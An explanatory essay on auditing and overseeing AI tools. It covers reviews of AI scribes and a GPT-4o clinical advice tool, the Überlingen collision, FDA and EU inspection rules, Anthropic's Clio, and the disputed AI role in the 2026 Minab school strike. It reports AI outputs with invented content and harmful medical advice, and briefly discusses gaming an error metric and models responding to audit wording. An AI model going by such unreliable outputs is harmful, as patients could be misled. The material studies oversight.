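Several health systems have reviewed samples of what their AI tools produce in everyday work. Most of these reviews concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial at UC Davis Health, which decided against BioButton. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports on a medical group in Hawaii. Greene's article *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* covers a ten-week trial at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system.

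*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool at 16 clinics in Kenya. Staff could press a button to send a patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and get suggestions about diagnosis and treatment.

| Review | Outputs reviewed | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 of 7,545 notes (4.7%) | Omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, a potentially serious error in 5.3% |
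| Harvey and colleagues | 494 of about 25,600 notes (1.9%) | 86.6% rated accurate, 82.5% rated thorough |
| Greene | 1,252 questionnaires from 63,000 visits (2.0%) | Average score of 4.35 out of 5, with thoroughness rated lowest |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 1,469 of 36,670 consultations that used the tool (4.0%) | Harmful advice in 7.8%, invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% |

Only the Kenyan review came close to a true spot-audit, in which outside reviewers check randomly selected cases. In the three scribe trials, doctors who had volunteered to use the tool rated notes from their own visits. At UC Davis, the organisers asked each doctor for 20 reviews, but the median doctor completed 11. Busy doctors may have skipped the longest or worst notes. If the reviewed notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error before doctors corrected them.

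Doctors reviewing their own visits have an advantage because they heard the conversation. The Kenyan reviewers had only the patient's record, including the notes GPT-4o had worked from. If a clinician had failed to write down a symptom, neither the model nor the reviewer would have had that information. An audit will therefore miss errors that depend on evidence the auditor also lacks.

The Kenyan review also found that the clinicians followed 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations at least in part, so they stopped fewer than half of them. Follow-up found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

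### How far reviewers agree

An audit's error rate also depends on who does the checking. In Kenya, reviewers classed 37 recommendations as major safety concerns, and one of the 30 reviewers flagged ten of them. Each reviewer read between 60 and 120 cases, so this reviewer made 27% of the major findings after reading at most about 8% of the sample. A later check found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. A second reviewer independently read a random 10% of the cases, which takes little extra reviewing and can reveal such differences.

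Reviewers agree more when the task has a clear right answer. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a system that turns questions into database queries. Its authors checked 200 randomly chosen items, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.87, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Medical notes are harder to judge. Kaiser Permanente's questionnaire was a modified version of a standard scale for rating notes. In an earlier study of emergency department notes, two sets of ratings on the standard scale had a correlation of only 0.07.

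*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which cites that result, measured how much the reviewing standard matters. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models then searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each suspected error. By this strict method, 31.3% of notes contained at least one confirmed error. Some notes described a physical examination although the consultation was a telephone call.

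The researchers then took 1,295 of the suspected errors and changed only the instruction to the reviewer. The reviewer confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in this part of the study contained an error. A doctor on the team checked a sample without knowing the verdicts and judged 20 of 21 confirmed errors to be real, along with all nine that the strict reviewers had rejected. The errors in the strict count were therefore mostly real, but the count left out many others.

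The notes did not come from live clinics, and human reviewers may be less sensitive to wording than AI models. But a hospital still can't safely compare its scribe's error rate with another hospital's unless both used the same standard, though it can track its own rate over time if it keeps the standard fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running AI coding systems, recommends recording the grader's version with every sample, so that a change in scoring isn't mistaken for a change in the system.

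The same work also advises including unflagged cases in the sample, as the audit of LinkedIn labels did. Flags can also be wrong. In the database study, the authors rechecked 234 queries, most of which an automated judge had flagged as faulty, and found that 148 of the flags were false.

### What an audit can change in an AI system

None of these reviews varied the sampling rate to see whether the AI system then made fewer errors, so none is equivalent to Olken's experiment. The closest evidence comes from the Princeton team's training experiment with a coding model, but the team adjusted the rewards for each outcome and did not compare audit rates.

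An upcoming audit also affects people and AI models differently. Village officials changed their plans when they heard that auditors were coming, but a deployed model doesn't become more careful because a hospital has scheduled an audit for next month. It might answer differently if its instructions mentioned the audit, but it would be responding to the wording and could do so even if the audit never took place. For most AI systems, the benefit of an audit therefore has to come from what people do with the results.

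A developer can use audit results in training, but this is slow, and many hospitals have no control over how the models they buy are trained. Restricting what the system may do is quicker. In Kenya, nearly half of the harmful recommendations involved an inappropriate medicine. A clinic that found this could stop the tool from suggesting medicines, or require a second opinion on them, while still using it to suggest diagnoses.

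Audit results can also change the supplier's behaviour. According to Greene, Kaiser Permanente's quality team was in frequent contact with the scribe's vendor, which made rapid improvements in response to users' feedback. This is weak evidence for random audits, because the feedback was voluntary, there was no comparison group, and the account comes from Kaiser Permanente itself. But a supplier's staff can anticipate an audit and risk losing a contract, so the Indonesian results apply more directly to the supplier than to the model.

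The result about relatives applies to hospital scribes too. If a hospital counts only invented statements, a supplier could reduce them by making the scribe write shorter notes, which would leave out more of what the patient said. Olken could detect what the official audits missed because the engineers measured the roads separately, and the villagers didn't know about the survey until the engineers arrived. A hospital could also keep some of its checks secret and change them between audits.

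## Accidents and rules where the evidence could not be checked

Audits find errors after the event, which is too late for a pilot who has half a minute to act. They also require someone who is allowed to see the evidence. Aviation regulators addressed the lack of time by telling pilots to obey a tested system. Some medical rules instead rely on clinicians being able to inspect the basis of the advice, and some courts appoint a delegate to examine evidence that a party to the case may not see. Another safeguard, showing people how old their data are, came under scrutiny after a missile hit an Iranian school in 2026.

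An accident report can reconstruct how a failure unfolded, sometimes second by second, but it can't show how often such failures happen, because investigators rarely study the cases in which people took the same risk and nothing went wrong.

### Obeying the alert over the controller

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control.

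Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger grows, it tells them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence:

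| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS says climb, as the crew begins to descend | TCAS says descend, and the crew soon does |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS says to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent to Zurich |
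| 8 | TCAS says to climb faster, but the descent continues | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had some of the evidence, since they had been discussing the Boeing's position on their display for more than a minute, but they could not see that the Boeing's system had issued an instruction to descend.

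The controller could not see this either, because his screen didn't show TCAS instructions. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The captain asked where it was, and the copilot gave the correct side, but the crew kept following the controller.

BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the alert. It also found deeper problems: the Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated having only one controller working during quiet periods at night, and the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted these rules differently.

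The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets these rules, later made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a website for pilots, notes that crews trained in the United States already gave TCAS priority over the controller.

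The rule makes sense partly because a needless climb only wastes some fuel and causes some inconvenience, while ignoring a correct alert can lead to a collision. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, a crew should obey whenever the chance that the alert is correct exceeds about one in 10,000, even if most alerts turn out to be unnecessary. The alert also outranks the controller because alerts are coordinated between the two aircraft, whereas a controller may give reasonable advice to one without knowing what the other is about to do.

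Engineers justify this trust by testing the system in many simulated encounters. They divide the risk of collision with TCAS by the risk without it to get the risk ratio. If 100 simulated encounters would end in a collision without the system and 20 do with it, the ratio is 0.2. The 20 must include any collisions the system causes.

Such a test depends on an assumption about the pilots, usually that they respond promptly and in the direction indicated. It therefore measures the safety of the system when crews comply. A crew that picks which alerts to follow loses some of that safety for both aircraft. At Überlingen, TCAS kept issuing descend instructions to the Boeing although the Tupolev was descending too. Engineers later changed the software so that it could more readily reverse its instructions when one aircraft did not comply.

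Few AI recommendations meet the conditions that make it reasonable to obey TCAS. TCAS does one narrow job, engineers can simulate the outcomes, and its software rarely changes. The Delft helicopter pilots who accepted poor route advice were using a system outside the conditions it could handle. Before telling nurses to follow every alert, a hospital would need similar evidence for its own patients and for the current version of its software.

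### A right to inspect the basis of advice

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals. One condition is that the program is intended to let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the program when making decisions about a patient.

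A program that fails this test is still legal, but it remains a device, so the FDA can require evidence about its safety and performance. In effect, the exemption lets a clinician's check replace the regulator's.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how it interprets the law. An exempt program must meet four conditions:

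- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation.

The first condition rules out many cases of hidden sensor data. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while the repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern. Software that turned a chest sensor's continuous readings into medical alerts would therefore normally remain a device, however well it explained the alerts. The boundary isn't always obvious, since one of the guidance's examples of potentially exempt software uses a lung patient's average daily step count.

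The fourth condition depends on time as well as access. FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet it because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the software's basis. FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it says is worse in urgent situations. For example, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on a certain kind of program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

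According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the 2022 guidance placed the time limit under the third condition. Moving it to the fourth makes the reason for the limit clearer, but neither version defines "time-critical". A developer whose program warns of a problem expected in two days can't be sure whether the program counts as time-critical.

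For decisions that allow more time, the guidance recommends showing which inputs the program needs and how good they must be. It also recommends describing in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The program should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for each patient.

One example is a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure. It shows how the patient's details match the criteria in clinical guidelines and whether any expected information is missing from the record. A doctor can open both the guidelines and the record to check this. Another program ranks cancer drugs using published studies. The doctor can read the studies but usually can't inspect the records of the patients who took part. "Reviewing the basis" can therefore mean checking the evidence itself or reading a trustworthy description of it.

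The legal test concerns whether the software is intended to let clinicians review its recommendations, not whether they do. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but a doctor who can review a recommendation in a test may not do so on a busy afternoon. The people given links to check Theta's answers seldom opened them. A hospital that wants to rely on staff review would have to measure how often staff check recommendations and how many errors they catch.

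The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A system is not exempt because its user can inspect the advice. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and human oversight measures.

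Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These powers would be useful to many overseers only if they had more information. For example, a nurse may be allowed to override an alert but lack the information to judge whether it is correct.

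Neither article gives the overseer a general right to see the data behind each recommendation. The closest thing to a compulsory cross-check is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions, for example in policing and border control, if the law considers it disproportionate.

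Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### A delegate who may see the evidence

A right to inspect data does not help an overseer who is not allowed to see it. British courts have faced this problem in national security cases. The government may want to deport someone because of intelligence reports, but argue that showing that person the reports would expose an informant. Since 1997, the court that hears such appeals has been able to use a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the person's interests in the secret part of the case.

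The government first discloses the evidence it considers safe to share, and the advocate can discuss it with the person. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate can't talk to the person about the case without permission. In closed hearings, from which the person and their own lawyers are excluded, the advocate can question witnesses, challenge the government's conclusions and argue that it should disclose more.

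Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, the judge here can read the secret evidence. The advocate's job is to find weaknesses in it, but some are ones only the excluded person can spot. If a report places him at a meeting on a certain day, he may be able to prove that he was in hospital that day. The advocate can't ask him about it without revealing what the report contains.

The European Court of Human Rights considered this limit in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about people Britain had detained as suspected terrorists. It accepted that special advocates could partly make up for the lack of disclosure, but only if the detainees knew enough about the allegations to give them useful instructions. For some detainees, the open evidence included details of particular meetings and purchases, which the court considered sufficient. For two others, it covered only large sums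 moving through one detainee's bank account and the other's alleged role in raising money through fraud. The evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret, so the court found that these two could not effectively challenge the case against them.

Later that year, Britain's highest court applied the same principle to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. The government had to tell suspects the essence of the allegations, even if it kept the sources secret. The rulings improved the arrangement, but a summary still leaves out details that the suspect might be able to correct. The cases also don't show how often an advocate's questions expose a mistake, because the public can't read the closed judgments.

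A hospital could use a similar delegate for an AI system that reads confidential psychiatric notes. An authorised doctor could check the notes behind a recommendation while the nurse saw only the conclusion. The British experience suggests that the doctor should also ask what the nurse knows. In the Nevada sepsis case, someone who checked only the software's data could have missed the dialysis catheter that Hart saw at the bedside.

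The delegate can also be software. AI companies want to know how people use their chatbots, but having staff read the conversations would invade users' privacy. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses language models to do most of the reading. A model first summarises features of each conversation, such as what the user wants to do. The software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a general description of each group without personal details. The system then discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see what each group is about and how large it is.

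Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics were known in advance, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That is good evidence that Clio can find broad patterns, though invented conversations may be tidier than real ones.

This kind of review can show a developer whether many users are asking for medical advice, but it is much less useful for finding a rare error. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to three people, their conversations may form a group too small to report, or be hidden in a large group about medicines. Lowering the minimum group size would reveal more errors but also make it easier to identify individual users.

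An analyst who can't open the conversations also can't tell whether a description is accurate. The models that write and check the descriptions may miss the same errors, especially if they come from the same company. A special advocate at least has a duty to challenge the other side. An automated reviewer would need its own track record, perhaps from conversations that users had agreed to share.

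### Showing the age of the data

In the remaining case, people were reportedly allowed to check the data and had a warning that it was old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a United Nations mission that reported 157 deaths, while a letter from 25 US senators gives at least 175.

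The Pentagon has not published its findings, so much of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. O'Connor notes that US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that American forces were involved.

Satellite images are firmer evidence about the site. They show that in 2013 the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards were in the same compound, and that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Anyone who compared recent images with the old ones could therefore have seen a reason to recheck the site.

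It is less certain what the military knew. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. The article also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old.

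CNN's sources describe a later failure, which Yuan (2026) recounts for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. According to this account, two target databases clearly marked information about Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Under pressure to supply targets quickly, staff first updated those that posed the most direct threat, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority targets, including the school, still had old information when the war began. Two of the sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

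If these accounts are accurate, showing the age of the data was not enough. Commanders could see from the warning that the evidence might be wrong, but the system still let them approve the target. A stronger rule would block approval until someone had compared the site with a recent image. It would work only if commanders could not easily override it, or had to record who overrode it and why.

The reports also suggest that showing a single date is not enough. Kaine (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a target despite the analyst's concerns. A database that showed only the latest review date could have made seven-year-old evidence look current. A useful provenance display would show both the date of the image and the date someone last approved its interpretation. It would also show unresolved doubts from other databases,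 which may matter more than either date.

The role of AI in the school strike is still disputed. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. With its help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. Anthropic's Claude model was part of the system. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, and that officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cited sources who blamed people.

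Later reports gave the software a larger role. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review had listed reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm among the causes. In October, EconoTimes cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India had reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

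These accounts are partly compatible. A program may work as designed and still recommend the wrong target if its database lists a school as a naval building. The recommendation can also make the mistake harder to notice by presenting old data as a fresh result. Semafor points out that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. In CNN's account, by contrast, commanders had a warning, but the reviewers and commanders may have seen different information. Only the full investigation could show who saw which images and warnings.

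Its release has been slow. Investigators reportedly submitted their work in April, according to *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), which includes the letter from the 25 senators. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would hold back the findings until after the elections on 3 November. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

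Neither inspection rule for civilian AI would have applied, because the FDA's guidance covers medical software and the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. However, the FDA doesn't count human review as a safeguard when people are unlikely to have time for it. By that standard, a commander's power to reject a target would have offered little protection if staff had no time to check the images.

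One known mistake among more than 1,000 targets isn't enough to estimate an error rate, because there may have been no others like it or many that reporters haven't found. No public source reports how many of the other targets relied on equally old information. A random audit of the target list against new satellite images could have estimated that number before the war began. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI tools can't tell whether they are making things better or worse.
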